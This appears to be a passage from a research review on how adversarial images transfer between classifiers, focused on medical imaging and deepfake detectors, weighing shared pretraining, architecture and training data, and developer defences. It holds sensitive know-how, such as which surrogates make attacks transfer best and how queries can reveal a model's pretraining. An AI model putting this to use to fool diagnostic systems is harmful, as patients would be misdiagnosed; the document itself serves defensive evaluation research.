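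Their attack method probably makes transfer look less predictable than it usually is, because it produces images that barely cross the surrogate's decision boundary. Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) show in *TREND* how much this can matter. Between ResNet18 networks that differed only in their random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training), 89.9% of adversarial examples made with projected gradient descent transferred. With the Carlini-Wagner attack, only 3.9% transferred when the attack stopped as soon as it had fooled the surrogate, compared with 82.9% when it had to make the surrogate confidently wrong, although the perturbations were also larger.

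Average transfer rates vary much less than single outcomes. In the same experiments, the standard deviation across seeds under projected gradient descent was between 0.3 and 4.3 percentage points, depending on the architecture, dataset and training method. If medical networks vary about as much, seed variation is too small to explain the 85-point retinal effect, but it could reverse the order of two factors with effects of 13 and 14 points, and perhaps even of two with effects of 31 and 25 points.

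The optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, may also matter. Ravikumar and colleagues call it critical. With the higher-confidence Carlini-Wagner attack, 88.3% of examples transferred from ResNet18 networks trained with stochastic gradient descent to networks trained with Adam, but only 14.9% transferred in the opposite direction. Much of this gap may come from perturbation size, because the attack made far smaller changes on the Adam-trained networks, and projected gradient descent, another attack, transferred well in both directions. Bortsova and colleagues used Adam throughout, so they did not test whether an attacker needs to know the optimizer. They also did not vary the fine-tuning method, which mattered most in the experiments of Arakelyan and colleagues.

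The medical figures also cover only two architectures, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, both of which are convolutional. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, measured transfer between 69 ImageNet classifiers and tested which of 13 design features best explained the differences. The most important feature was whether the network was convolutional, a transformer or an MLP-Mixer (a design that uses neither convolution nor attention). The medical figures may therefore understate what an attacker loses by using a convolutional surrogate against a transformer.

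Knowing only a network's type can still mislead an attacker. Hwang and colleagues grouped the 69 networks by how well attacks transferred between them, and ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, fell into a group of mostly transformers. Like several of those transformers, it first cuts the image into small patches.

### Sixty deepfake detectors

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* is the best test outside medicine of how these factors compare. A deepfake detector classifies a picture of a face as either authentic or fake, meaning manipulated or generated. The researchers trained one detector for each combination of six architectures (three convolutional and three transformer), two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet or face recognition) and five training sets. Four of the sets each contained one type of fake, such as swapped or edited faces, and the fifth contained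 all four types. The researchers used each of the 60 detectors to craft adversarial examples against the other 59, which gave 3,540 pairs per attack.

They altered 2,000 fake images on each detector, changing each pixel by up to 8 grey levels. The success rate is the share of fakes that the target had correctly flagged but accepted as authentic after the attack.

A simple average over all pairs with the same architecture could mislead, because those pairs might also differ from the rest in other ways. The researchers therefore used matched comparisons. To measure the value of the architecture, they fixed the pretraining and training set of both detectors. For example, the surrogate might have ImageNet pretraining and swapped faces, and the target face-recognition pretraining and edited faces. With six architectures on each side, this gives 36 pairs, of which 6 share an architecture and 30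 do not. The researchers subtracted the average success rate of the 30 from that of the 6, repeated this for every other such setting, and averaged the differences:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H}\big(\bar{A}_h^{\,same} - \bar{A}_h^{\,different}\big)$$

Here $H$ is the set of settings, $|H|$ is their number, and $\bar{A}_h$ is the average success rate within setting $h$, calculated separately for pairs that share the feature and pairs that do not. The uncertainty estimate comes from leaving out one detector at a time and recalculating the result.

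The experiments used two attacks. AutoAttack runs several standard methods against the surrogate. CW-EOT is a Carlini-Wagner attack that looks for a perturbation that still works after small random rotations, shifts, size changes and added noise. The table gives the percentage-point gain in success rate from each shared feature, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Shared feature | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
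|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.34 (18.88 to 25.80) | 13.48 (9.71 to 17.25) |
| Pretraining | 9.39 (7.58 to 11.20) | 21.25 (16.42 to 26.09) |
| Training data | 3.19 (1.68 to 4.70) | 19.03 (14.60 to 23.46) |
| Type of network only | 3.73 (1.70 to 5.77) | 7.12 (4.35 to 9.88) |

All four features helped the attacker under both attacks, but their ranking depended on the attack. Sharing the exact architecture helped most under AutoAttack, while sharing the pretraining or the training data helped most under CW-EOT. The intervals for pretraining and training data overlap under CW-EOT, so it is unclear which matters more. The evidence that the ranking differs between attacks is much stronger. Leaving out any one architecture or training set did not change the main pattern.

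A gain that is small in percentage points can also be large in relative terms. Under AutoAttack, the average success rate was 12% when the two detectors had the same pretraining and only 2% or 3% when they did not. The 9-point gain therefore means that shared pretraining made the attack at least four times as likely to succeed.

The researchers trained only one detector for each combination, so no surrogate matched its target in architecture, pretraining and training data at once. Each comparison therefore measures the value of matching one of these while something else differs. The 85-point retinal effect comes from networks that shared all three, so it is not a good comparison for these results.

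### The best of many surrogates

The success rate averaged only 7.21% with AutoAttack and 19.52% with CW-EOT across all surrogates other than the target itself. The researchers then counted an image as a success if any perturbation from a pool of surrogates fooled the target. By this measure, the success rate was 64.48%, even though the pool excluded surrogates with the target's architecture and those whose training data contained all of the target's fakes.

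The gap is so large partly because different surrogates fool the target on different images. If ten surrogates each fooled it on a separate 6% of the images, their average success rate would be 6%, but this measure would give 60%. For most targets, the pool held 30 surrogates with two attacks each, which produced 60 altered versions of every image.

An attacker who can submit an image only once has to choose one of these versions without knowing which will work, so 64.48% is an upper bound on what they could achieve with this pool. To reach it, they would need to see the target's answers or submit the same image dozens of times. A better attack or a different pool could exceed it.

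The figure also does not describe an attacker who knows nothing about the target, because half of the surrogates in the pool shared the target's pretraining. Sharing the pretraining added 21 points under CW-EOT, so the success rate would probably be lower without those surrogates.

### From faces to medical images

The results probably depend on the attack method for medical classifiers too. Bortsova and colleagues averaged over two closely related attacks and assumed that the altered image went straight into the network. An attacker who expects a hospital's software to crop or resize images might prefer an attack like CW-EOT, which could change the ranking of the factors.

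Shared pretraining can help an attacker even when the two models have different architectures. In the deepfake study, 750 of the 870 matched comparisons for pretraining involved detectors with different architectures, which could not have started from the same weights, and sharing the pretraining still helped. Among medical images, it also helped across architectures on retinal photographs and, more weakly, on X-rays, but not on pathology slides.

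The deepfake results are more relevant to choosing between ImageNet weights and weights from medical images than to deciding whether to pretrain at all, because every detector was pretrained. If developers could use either set of weights, an attacker could start from the wrong one. But ImageNet and face-recognition pretraining both use everyday photographs, and the results might differ for weights learned from X-rays.

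The 19-point figure for training data is the hardest to apply to hospitals. The detectors with different training sets were trained on different kinds of fake images but the same authentic ones. The closest medical equivalent is a surrogate trained on the same healthy patients as the target model but a different disease. An attacker with another hospital's archive would usually have images of the same disease from different patients.

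## Why shared pretraining makes attacks transfer

An attack transfers when a change that raises the surrogate's loss also raises the target's. For small changes, transfer depends on how well the two models' gradients agree. There are three competing explanations for why shared pretraining would make the gradients agree. The two networks may stay alike because they started from the same weights and changed little during fine-tuning. They may keep the same useful ImageNet features even if their weights differ. Or they may inherit ImageNet features that tiny perturbations easily disrupt. Each explanation has some support, but none predicts the reversal on pathology slides.

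### Transfer to first order

Let $g$ be the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the pixels, and $\hat{g}$ the surrogate's gradient for the same image. If the attacker changes each pixel $i$ by a small amount $\delta_i$, the target's loss rises by about $\sum_i \delta_i g_i$. The attacker can't see $g$, so the fast gradient sign method uses the surrogate's signs and sets $\delta_i = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\hat{g}_i)$. The rise in the target's loss is then

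$$\Delta L \approx \epsilon \sum_i g_i \, \mathrm{sign}(\hat{g}_i) \;\le\; \epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

The right-hand side is the white-box maximum, which an attacker with the target's weights reaches by getting every sign right.

Suppose an image has four pixels and the target's gradient is (3, −1, 2, −2). To first order, a white-box attack can raise the target's loss by at most (3 + 1 + 2 + 2)$\epsilon$ = 8$\epsilon$. A surrogate with gradient signs (+, +, +, −) is wrong only on the second pixel and gives an increase of (3 − 1 + 2 + 2)$\epsilon$ = 6$\epsilon$. A surrogate with signs (+, −, −, +) gives (3 + 1 − 2 − 2)$\epsilon$ = 0, although half of its signs are right, because the two wrong pixels account for half of the gradient's total magnitude. If they accounted for more than half, the perturbation would lower the target's loss.

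On a real image, an attack can transfer even if the surrogate's gradient agrees only slightly with the target's. If the target's gradient were equally large at each of the 786,432 input values of a 512-by-512 colour photograph, a surrogate with 55% of the signs right would achieve 10% of the white-box maximum. Random signs would typically achieve about 0.1%, in either direction, which is why shuffled noise barely affected the networks that Bortsova and colleagues tested.

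Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the same result for perturbations with a limit on their overall length instead of on each pixel. In that case, the share of the white-box maximum that the attack achieves is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

$$R = \frac{\hat{g} \cdot g}{\lVert \hat{g} \rVert \, \lVert g \rVert}$$

"Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?" (Demontis et al., 2019) defines gradient alignment as how similar two models' loss gradients are for the same input. In its tests on handwritten digits and Android malware, attacks transferred better between models with better-aligned gradients. The paper did not test medical images.

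The formula also includes the size of the target's gradient, which affects how vulnerable the target is to attacks from any surrogate. Pretraining could change this size, the gradient's alignment with the surrogate's, or both. On retinal photographs, size can't be the main cause of transfer, because attacks badly damaged pretrained targets only when the surrogate was also pretrained.

The approximation is less accurate for iterative attacks because the gradients change as the image changes. These attacks work best when the two models have similar gradients at every step. This may be why projected gradient descent did better relative to the single-step attack when transferred between pretrained retinal networks than between randomly initialized ones.

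### The distance between decision boundaries

Bortsova and colleagues suggest that pretraining brings the decision boundaries of two models closer together. They rely on *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), which measured how far an image must move in a given direction before each model's prediction changes. The difference between the two distances is the gap between the boundaries in that direction.

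For two neural networks that read handwritten digits, the surrogate's decision boundary was on average 1.64 units from the image in the adversarial direction, and the target's boundary was 0.32 units from the surrogate's. A perturbation about 2 units long would therefore typically cross both boundaries, and the attack allowed perturbations of up to 5 units.

The neural network's decision boundaries were also close to those of much simpler models, such as logistic regression, so transfer does not require shared starting weights. But adversarial examples may not transfer between two models even when both are accurate. Tramèr and colleagues altered the digit images so that attacks no longer transferred between a linear model and a quadratic one.

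Bortsova and colleagues did not measure the gap between their networks' decision boundaries. Even if the gap proved smaller between pretrained networks, researchers would still need to find out how pretraining shrinks it.

### The same starting weights

Fine-tuning often leaves a network's weights close to their pretrained values. *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations* (2019) found that this happened even on datasets unlike ImageNet. It also found that networks trained from different initial weights could end up far apart even on the same dataset.

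*What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) found that two pretrained ResNet-50 networks had closer weights after training than two randomly initialized ones, but that the difference was smaller on chest X-rays than on clip art. On CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset, the straight-line distance between the weights was 200 for the pretrained pair and 255 for the randomly initialized pair. On clip art, the distances were 178 and 822.

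Each pretrained X-ray network had moved 237 units from the ImageNet weights, further than the two networks were from each other. If they had moved that far in unrelated directions, they would have ended about 336 units apart. They must have moved partly in the same direction, so their similarity does not come only from staying near their shared starting weights.

Neyshabur and colleagues then blended the weights of two trained networks in varying proportions. Blends of two pretrained networks worked about as well as the originals, but blends of two randomly initialized networks did clearly worse, even when both networks had started from the same random weights. Something about the ImageNet weights must therefore help keep two networks this similar, because an identical start is not enough.

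Raghu and colleagues found that the lowest layers of large networks changed little during medical training, whether the networks started from ImageNet weights or random ones. A much smaller network changed more and lost some of the edge-detecting filters it had learned from ImageNet. If attacks transfer because networks stay close to shared starting weights, they should transfer less well between small pretrained networks than between large ones.

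As Bortsova and colleagues argue, identical weights are unlikely to be the only cause, because pretraining also increased transfer between different architectures on retinal photographs and X-rays.

Their results also suggest roughly how much identical weights might add. Against a pretrained target of a different architecture, pretraining the surrogate gained the attacker 67 points of retained AUC on retinal photographs, 11 on X-rays and none on pathology slides. When the architectures matched, the gain was 18, 20 and 12 points larger, respectively. The gain across architectures varies much more with the type of image than this extra gain does. Two causes could explain the difference, one that depends on the images and one that requires a shared architecture or shared weights.

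The 18-point estimate for the retinal target may be too low because the target's AUC could not fall any further. The 12-point estimate for pathology slides depends almost entirely on DenseNet-121. Two networks with the same architecture might also learn more similar features from ImageNet than two with different architectures, even if they start from different initial weights.

### The same ImageNet features

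Raghu et al. and Neyshabur et al. both measured how similar the features of two ResNet-50 networks were after medical training. Raghu et al. used canonical correlation, which finds the combinations of features in one network that best match combinations in the other. Neyshabur et al. used kernel alignment, which measures whether images with similar features in one network also have similar features in the other. A score of 1 means a perfect match on either measure, but scores on one can't be compared with scores on the other.

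| Part of the network | Canonical correlation, pretrained pair | Canonical correlation, random pair | Kernel alignment, pretrained pair | Kernel alignment, random pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Block 1 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Block 2 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Block 3 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Block 4 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

Pretrained pairs are more alike at every depth on both measures, and the difference is smallest near the output. Raghu and colleagues conclude that networks reuse ImageNet features mainly in the lowest layers.

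Similarity in the lowest layers could still matter a lot for transfer. In a convolutional network, the gradient at the pixels is a weighted sum of the first layer's filters, so attacks on two networks with similar filters produce perturbations made of similar small patterns. But the deeper layers set the weights, so similar filters don't guarantee that the two networks' gradients have the same sign at each pixel.

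Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, tested how much medical networks rely on ImageNet features. They compared networks initialized with ImageNet weights to networks initialized with random weights that had the same mean and variance in each layer. The random weights keep the scale of the ImageNet weights but not the features, so the difference in performance shows how much the features contribute. The table gives the score with the scale only, then the score with the full ImageNet weights.

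| Dataset | Images | Measure | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019 (skin) | 25,333 | Recall | 0.629 / 0.758 | 0.635 / 0.795 |
| APTOS 2019 (retina) | 3,662 | Kappa (agreement with the correct grade) | 0.796 / 0.873 | 0.848 / 0.888 |
| CheXpert (chest X-ray) | 224,316 | AUC | 0.787 / 0.797 | 0.794 / 0.800 |
| PatchCamelyon (pathology) | 327,680 | AUC | 0.956 / 0.958 | 0.959 / 0.960 |

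ImageNet features helped more on retinal photographs than on X-rays, and hardly at all on pathology slides. In Bortsova and colleagues' experiment, pretraining also increased transfer most on retinal photographs, less on X-rays and least on pathology slides. This supports the explanation that shared features cause the part of the increase that varies with image type. It also suggests that skin classifiers are highly vulnerable to transferred attacks, which fits Minagi and colleagues' results on skin images.

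The comparison is rough because the measures differ and the retinal dataset was by far the smallest. Bortsova and colleagues trained on about ten times as many retinal photographs, so their models may have kept fewer ImageNet features.

Bortsova and colleagues also argue that a network that gains more accuracy from pretraining retains more of what it learned from ImageNet, which would explain why transfer rose with the accuracy gain. A result from Raghu and colleagues weakens this argument. With 10,000 retinal photographs, pretraining raised the AUC of ResNet-50 from 93.3% to 94.8%, but random weights with the same scale as the ImageNet-pretrained weights already reached 94.4%. Most of the gain therefore did not require ImageNet features.

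*Revisiting Hidden Representations in Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging* (2023) compared ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet with others pretrained on RadImageNet, a collection of radiology images. Across seven medical tasks, the similarity between a network before and after fine-tuning did not correlate with its gain in performance. A large accuracy gain is therefore not a reliable sign of how much a network has kept of what it learned from ImageNet.

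The two kinds of network also had different internal features, which seemed to diverge further during fine-tuning, yet they made similar predictions on clean images. The study did not include attacks, but attacking these networks would help test whether shared features drive transfer. If they do, adversarial examples made on an ImageNet surrogate should fool a RadImageNet target much less often than an ImageNet target, even though all three models make similar diagnoses.

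### Fragile features that survive fine-tuning

Non-robust features help a network classify ordinary images but change drastically under a tiny perturbation. In *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021) argue that fine-tuned networks inherit these features from ImageNet pretraining. They used white-box projected gradient descent to attack ResNet-18 networks on seven non-medical datasets, comparing networks trained from random weights with fine-tuned ones. The table gives accuracy before and after the attack for three of the datasets.

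| Dataset | Random start | ImageNet start |
|---|---|---|
| Pets (breeds of cats and dogs) | 60.6% / 40.2% | 89.8% / 15.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (small everyday images) | 95.4% / 57.3% | 95.5% / 1.3% |
| Alphabet (noisy pictures of letters) | 100% / 99.9% | 99.9% / 2.9% |

On CIFAR-10 and Alphabet, pretraining barely improved accuracy but made the networks far easier to attack. If medical networks behave the same way, pretraining could make them more vulnerable even when it brings no noticeable improvement in accuracy.

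These attacks used the target's own weights, so they show that pretrained networks are fragile, but not that the networks share a weakness. Two further experiments give better evidence of a shared weakness. In the first, Zhang and colleagues computed a universal perturbation on a fine-tuned letter classifier and tested it on earlier versions of the same network. It already worked very well at the start of fine-tuning, so the weakness probably came from pretraining on ImageNet rather than from fine-tuning on letters.

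In the second test, Minagi and colleagues computed a universal perturbation on the original ImageNet network and applied it to other classifiers. It clearly reduced the accuracy of classifiers fine-tuned from that network but had a negligible effect on classifiers trained from random weights. They did not run this test on medical images. Part of the difference may be because the networks trained from random weights were harder to fool in general. Attacking them with a perturbation computed on another randomly initialized network would show how much of the difference this explains.

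Fragility inherited from pretraining could also enlarge the target's gradient. When Zhang and colleagues perturbed pictures of letters, the features of an ImageNet network changed about 11 times as steeply as those of a network trained on letters. A larger gradient would make a pretrained target more vulnerable to attacks made with any surrogate whose gradient is at all aligned with its own.

Zhang and colleagues also found that fine-tuned networks were generally more fragile when the new dataset was less like ImageNet. This is hard to reconcile with the medical results. PatchCamelyon, the pathology dataset, was the least similar to ImageNet of the five medical datasets by the distance measure that Matsoukas and colleagues used, so pretraining should have done the most harm there. Training size may explain the conflict, since the pathology networks had 147,456 images to help them replace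 what they had learned from ImageNet, while the letter classifiers had 26,000.

### Explaining the pathology reversal

The table compares what each explanation implies for pathology slides with what Bortsova and colleagues found for networks of the same architecture.

| Explanation | Full-size training set | Small training set for the target |
|---|---|---|
| Same starting weights | Pretrained pairs transfer somewhat better | Pretrained pairs transfer better |
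| Same ImageNet features | Almost no difference | Pretrained pairs transfer slightly better |
| Inherited fragile features | Pretrained pairs transfer much better | Pretrained pairs transfer much better |
| Actual result | Pretrained pairs transfer worse | Pretrained pairs transfer slightly better |

Each explanation gives a reason why pretrained networks would resemble each other, but none explains why randomly initialized networks would, so none predicts the reversal. Two of them fit the result with small training sets, but the difference in that result was tiny.

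Attacks transferred well between randomly initialized pathology networks only when the networks shared both an architecture and training images. These networks may have learned fragile patterns specific to those images, while pretrained networks, which already had usable features, may have learned fewer of them. A pretrained target would then lack many of the weaknesses that attacks from a randomly initialized surrogate exploit, which is consistent with the target retaining 82% of its AUC against such attacks.

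This could also explain why the reversal disappeared with small training sets. In that experiment, the surrogate and the target trained on different images, so randomly initialized networks would have lost the patterns they shared. The cause would be the loss of overlap between the training sets, not the smaller number of images.

The idea is speculative, but the missing transfer test between two pretrained networks trained on different halves of the images would check it. On pathology slides, the matching randomly initialized pair of the same architecture retained 77%. If the pretrained pair retained less than that, the reversal would depend on shared images, but if it retained more, the reversal would not depend on them and the idea would be wrong.

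Matsoukas and colleagues found that DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, reached an AUC of 0.916 on PatchCamelyon when initialized with only the scale of the ImageNet weights, and 0.962 with the full weights. Transformers therefore use ImageNet features on pathology slides. If shared pretraining didn't improve attack transfer between convolutional architectures because those networks reused so few features, it should improve transfer for pretrained transformers.

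### Separating the explanations

In the experiment by Bortsova and colleagues, pretrained networks of the same architecture shared both their starting weights and their ImageNet features. To separate the effects of the two, researchers could train surrogates and targets of one architecture on the same medical images, using four kinds of initialization, and compare each kind with pairs that start from ordinary random weights.

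| Start of the surrogate and target | What they share at the start | What strong transfer would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The same random weights | Exact weights, but no ImageNet features | An identical start is enough |
| Different random weights with ImageNet's scale | Only the scale of the weights | Neither exact weights nor features are needed |
| Weights from two separate ImageNet training runs | ImageNet features, but not exact weights | Shared features are enough |
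| The same public ImageNet weights | Exact weights and ImageNet features | The usual pretraining effect is present |

The two separate ImageNet runs would be the most informative. If attacks transferred as well between networks from those runs as between networks from the same public weights, sharing identical weights would add little to transfer. Raghu and colleagues considered retraining on ImageNet for each repetition of their experiments, but kept one set of pretrained weights because developers do the same.

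Separating the effects of useful and fragile features would require another pair of models, starting from ImageNet weights trained to resist adversarial examples. Comparing networks of different sizes could also help. Zhang and colleagues found that larger pretrained networks lost less of their accuracy under attack. The largest lost 69%, while the smallest lost 81%. Transfer should therefore weaken as networks grow if inherited fragility causes it, but the results of Raghu and colleagues suggest that it should strengthen if shared starting weights are the cause.

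For every pair, researchers could also calculate what share of the white-box maximum the surrogate's signs achieve on the target's gradient. They could do this now with the networks that Bortsova and colleagues published, using only one gradient from each model per image. If pretrained retinal pairs did not agree much better than random ones, gradient alignment on clean images could not explain the effect.

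## Whether avoiding pretraining or keeping the design secret protects a model

Nobody has settled why shared pretraining helps attacks transfer, but developers still have to choose starting weights and decide what to publish. Bortsova and colleagues advise them to make their models harder to imitate by using fewer standard components and disclosing less about the design. But giving up pretraining can greatly reduce accuracy, and a secret design helps only until an attacker learns or guesses it.

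### The advice to developers

Bortsova and colleagues recommend explicit defences for systems whose users might have a motive to manipulate the output and be able to alter the input undetected. Such defences include training the network to resist adversarial examples and trying to detect altered images. They accept that every known defence is only partly effective. For example, an altered image may make the model's prediction less certain, which could reveal the attack, but an attacker who expects this check can get around it.

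They therefore also want developers to make it harder for an attacker to train a similar surrogate. Developers should withhold the architecture, the initialization, the names of any public training datasets, and details of the patients and scanners behind the training images. Developers should also consider a customized architecture, random initialization and less reliance on public data. But they should not keep their evaluation methods and test data secret, because that would make it harder to ensure the system is safe.

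Bortsova and colleagues recommend redesigning a system only as a complement to explicit defences, and only if the redesign neither significantly lowers performance nor substantially slows development. Random initialization often fails to meet these conditions. On retinal photographs, it lowered clean AUC from 0.94 to 0.86, and from 0.88 to 0.61 with a small training set. Training can also take longer. Minagi and colleagues trained their randomly initialized networks for six times as many passes through the images as their pretrained ones.

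Public ImageNet weights fit only the architecture they were trained in, so a developer who customized the architecture would have to repeat the ImageNet training or do without it. An unusual design is also not always safer. *Brain Tumor Classifiers Under Attack* (2026) compared three families of networks on brain scans, and the one with dilated convolutions (filters that skip pixels to cover a wider area) was among the more vulnerable to transferred attacks.

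### The price of giving up pretraining

Whether random initialization is worth its cost depends on how often attacks happen. Let $c$ be the clean AUC that a developer loses by giving up pretraining, and $g$ the AUC gained under attack. If a share $p$ of images is adversarial, a simple average gives a loss of $(1-p)c$ and a gain of $pg$. The two are equal when

$$p = \frac{c}{c+g}$$

The table applies this to the AUCs that Bortsova and colleagues measured. It assumes that the attacker always uses a surrogate with the target's architecture and type of initialization, which gave the strongest attacks on average in their experiments.

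| Images | Training set | Clean AUC lost | AUC gained under attack | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | Full | 0.08 | 0.44 | 15% |
| Retina | Small | 0.27 | 0.47 | 36% |
| Chest X-ray | Full | 0.03 | 0.17 | 15% |
| Chest X-ray | Small | 0.05 | 0.05 | 50% |
| Pathology | Full | 0.00 | −0.20 | None: random start never better |
| Pathology | Small | −0.02 | 0.05 | None: random start always better |

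Random initialization reduces performance on unaltered images most for retinal photographs, where it also gives the most protection against attacks. With the full training set, the pretrained retinal model is better on average unless attackers alter more than about 15% of images. That would be a high rate of fraud. Bortsova and colleagues cite an estimate that fraud and error together account for 6.19% of health spending worldwide, although shares of spending and images aren't directly comparable. With the small training set, the break-even share is 36%, but at that share both models average an AUC of about 0.61, which is too low for clinical use.

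The X-ray figures are less certain because the differences are small. With the full training set, rounding alone could put the break-even share anywhere from 10% to 20%.

Averaging AUCs is only a rough guide, because AUC compares pairs of patients. When attackers alter some images, many pairs contain one altered image and one clean one. If attackers alter the same share $p$ of sick and healthy patients' images, the true AUC is

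$$AUC(p) = (1-p)^2 A_{cc} + p(1-p)\,(A_{ca}+A_{ac}) + p^2 A_{aa}$$

The first subscript refers to the sick patient's image and the second to the healthy patient's, with $c$ for clean and $a$ for altered. Bortsova and colleagues measured only $A_{cc}$ and $A_{aa}$. The simple average is correct only if $A_{ca}+A_{ac}$ equals $A_{cc}+A_{aa}$. If the pretrained retinal model ranked every mixed pair wrongly too, its AUC with 15% of images altered would be 0.68, not the 0.80 that the simple average gives. The randomly initialized model would probably also do worse on mixed pairs, so the break-even share could rise or fall.

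The calculation also treats all errors alike. A less accurate model harms patients in everyday use, whereas an attack changes the results only for the images that someone alters. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that any loss of accuracy on unaltered images may be unacceptable if attacks are very unlikely and the errors they cause are not serious. In medicine such errors can be serious, so a developer has to weigh how likely an attack is and how much harm it could do.

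### Keeping the design secret

Keeping a model's details secret does not reduce its accuracy, but Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence should not depend on secrecy. They follow Kerckhoffs's principle, a 19th-century rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows how it works. They allow small secrets, such as an encryption key, if the defender can easily replace them after a leak and an attacker cannot work them out by querying the system.

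A classifier's architecture and starting weights are hard to replace and hard to keep secret. To replace them, the developer would have to train and evaluate a new model. An attacker with query access could submit adversarial images made with several surrogate models and see which ones worked. For a retinal model, this would quickly reveal whether it was pretrained, since only images made with pretrained surrogates were highly effective against pretrained targets. Even without queries, an attacker could guess ImageNet pretraining because it is so common.

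Training images are harder to work out from queries, and keeping them private weakened transfer between randomly initialized networks. But keeping the images private does not stop an attacker who has the trained model's weights, as Minagi and colleagues showed with perturbations made from everyday photographs. Withholding details is therefore a reasonable extra precaution against an outsider who cannot query the model, but a poor reason to leave out other defences.

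### Disclosure rules

The law may also limit what developers can withhold. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes medical AI as high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale. Developers of such systems must prepare technical documentation for the authorities, covering the design, the training data and any pretrained systems they built on. The authorities must protect trade secrets, so this duty doesn't stop developers from keeping the design from the public. Later amendments may have changed how the Act applies to medical devices.

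The Act also requires developers to tell the organizations that use a system about its performance and, where appropriate, its training data. This conflicts more directly with the advice to withhold details, because a dishonest doctor may work for one of those organizations. Bortsova and colleagues do not discuss such rules in their recommendations, but their exception for evaluation methods would make it easier to comply.

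### Worst-case and realistic attackers

Researchers also disagree about which attacker a developer should test against. Carlini and colleagues want developers to test against an attacker who has the model's weights, knows the defence and adapts the attack to it. If that attacker fails, less informed ones should fail too, but a model that resists a poorly informed attacker may still be fooled by a better-informed one. Athalye and Carlini (2018) add in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* that, in their experience, defences that fail against white-box attacks tend to fail against black-box ones too.

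*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) proposes that the assumed attacker should at least know the architecture and training algorithm and be able to query the model. Bortsova and colleagues never allow queries, so all their attackers fall below this minimum.

Bortsova and colleagues accept the value of worst-case tests but also want realistic ones, because a real attacker is unlikely to know everything about the target. The medical evidence supports the case for realistic tests. In tests by Finlayson and colleagues, white-box attacks reduced the AUC of all three classifiers to 0.000, so such attacks can't show which of several undefended designs is safer. Transferred attacks can, since retinal networks kept anywhere from 0% to 100% of their AUC, depending on how they were trained. Bortsova and colleagues also suggest that companies test their closed products privately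 against the most likely attackers, without publishing which attacks they tried.

In their checklist, Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming a realistic adversary when a defence is meant for security, and they include a transfer test. For that test, they recommend using a surrogate as similar to the target as possible, and say that attacks designed to fool several surrogates at once work better.

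Researchers who run realistic tests can easily underestimate the attacker. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) found that surrogates from an earlier stage of training produced stronger attacks than a surrogate with the target's architecture and training procedure, which researchers had assumed was the worst case for transfer. In the study of deepfake detectors, attacks that tried many surrogates also succeeded far more often than attacks with the average surrogate. The medical results are therefore better for comparing designs than for showing that any one of them is safe, and the break-even shares could change if attackers used stronger surrogates.

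### Pretraining that resists attacks

Three alternatives are meant to keep the benefits of pretraining without the weakness: pretraining on adversarial examples, combining several pretrained networks, and pretraining on private medical images. No published study appears to have tested any of them against attacks transferred to a medical classifier.

The first builds on adversarial training, in which the developer computes new adversarial examples at each step and trains the network to classify them correctly. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, did this on downsized ImageNet images and then again on CIFAR-10. Under a white-box attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8 grey levels, the network's accuracy was 57.4%, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 alone. Its accuracy on clean images was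 87.1%, lower than the 96.0% of an ordinary network, which scored 0.0% under attack.

A medical developer might prefer to download robust weights and fine-tune them as usual. Zhang and colleagues tested this on non-medical images. They also tested their own method, which adds a penalty during fine-tuning when small changes to an image cause large changes in its features. The table gives accuracy before and after a white-box attack.

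| ImageNet pretraining | Fine-tuning | Pets | Cars | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 89.8% / 15.7% | 81.3% / 18.6% | 95.5% / 1.3% |
| Adversarial | Ordinary | 86.0% / 75.4% | 61.9% / 45.5% | 95.8% / 66.1% |
| Ordinary | Adversarial | 40.3% / 31.6% | 70.4% / 44.0% | 80.7% / 74.5% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 71.5% / 64.5% | 65.4% / 59.0% | 90.9% / 86.9% |
| Adversarial | With the penalty | 86.5% / 77.7% | 64.8% / 53.5% | 95.6% / 88.6% |

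Adversarial pretraining followed by ordinary fine-tuning kept much of the robustness on all three datasets. The drop in clean accuracy ranged from zero on CIFAR-10 to 19 percentage points on cars, so a developer would have to measure it for each medical task.

The attack was also very weak. Zhang and colleagues give its budget as 0.5 without stating the scale, but this must mean half a grey level, because a change of half the full intensity range could turn any picture plain grey. Bortsova and colleagues allowed about five times as much, and the protection might be much smaller at that larger budget.

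Starting from robust weights, produced by adversarial pretraining, might not prevent transfer either. Bortsova and colleagues argue both sides and leave the question open. Adversarial pretraining exposes a network to a larger and more varied set of attacked images, which should help it resist attacks. But two networks that start from the same robust weights may still resemble each other, so an attack on one could transfer to the other.

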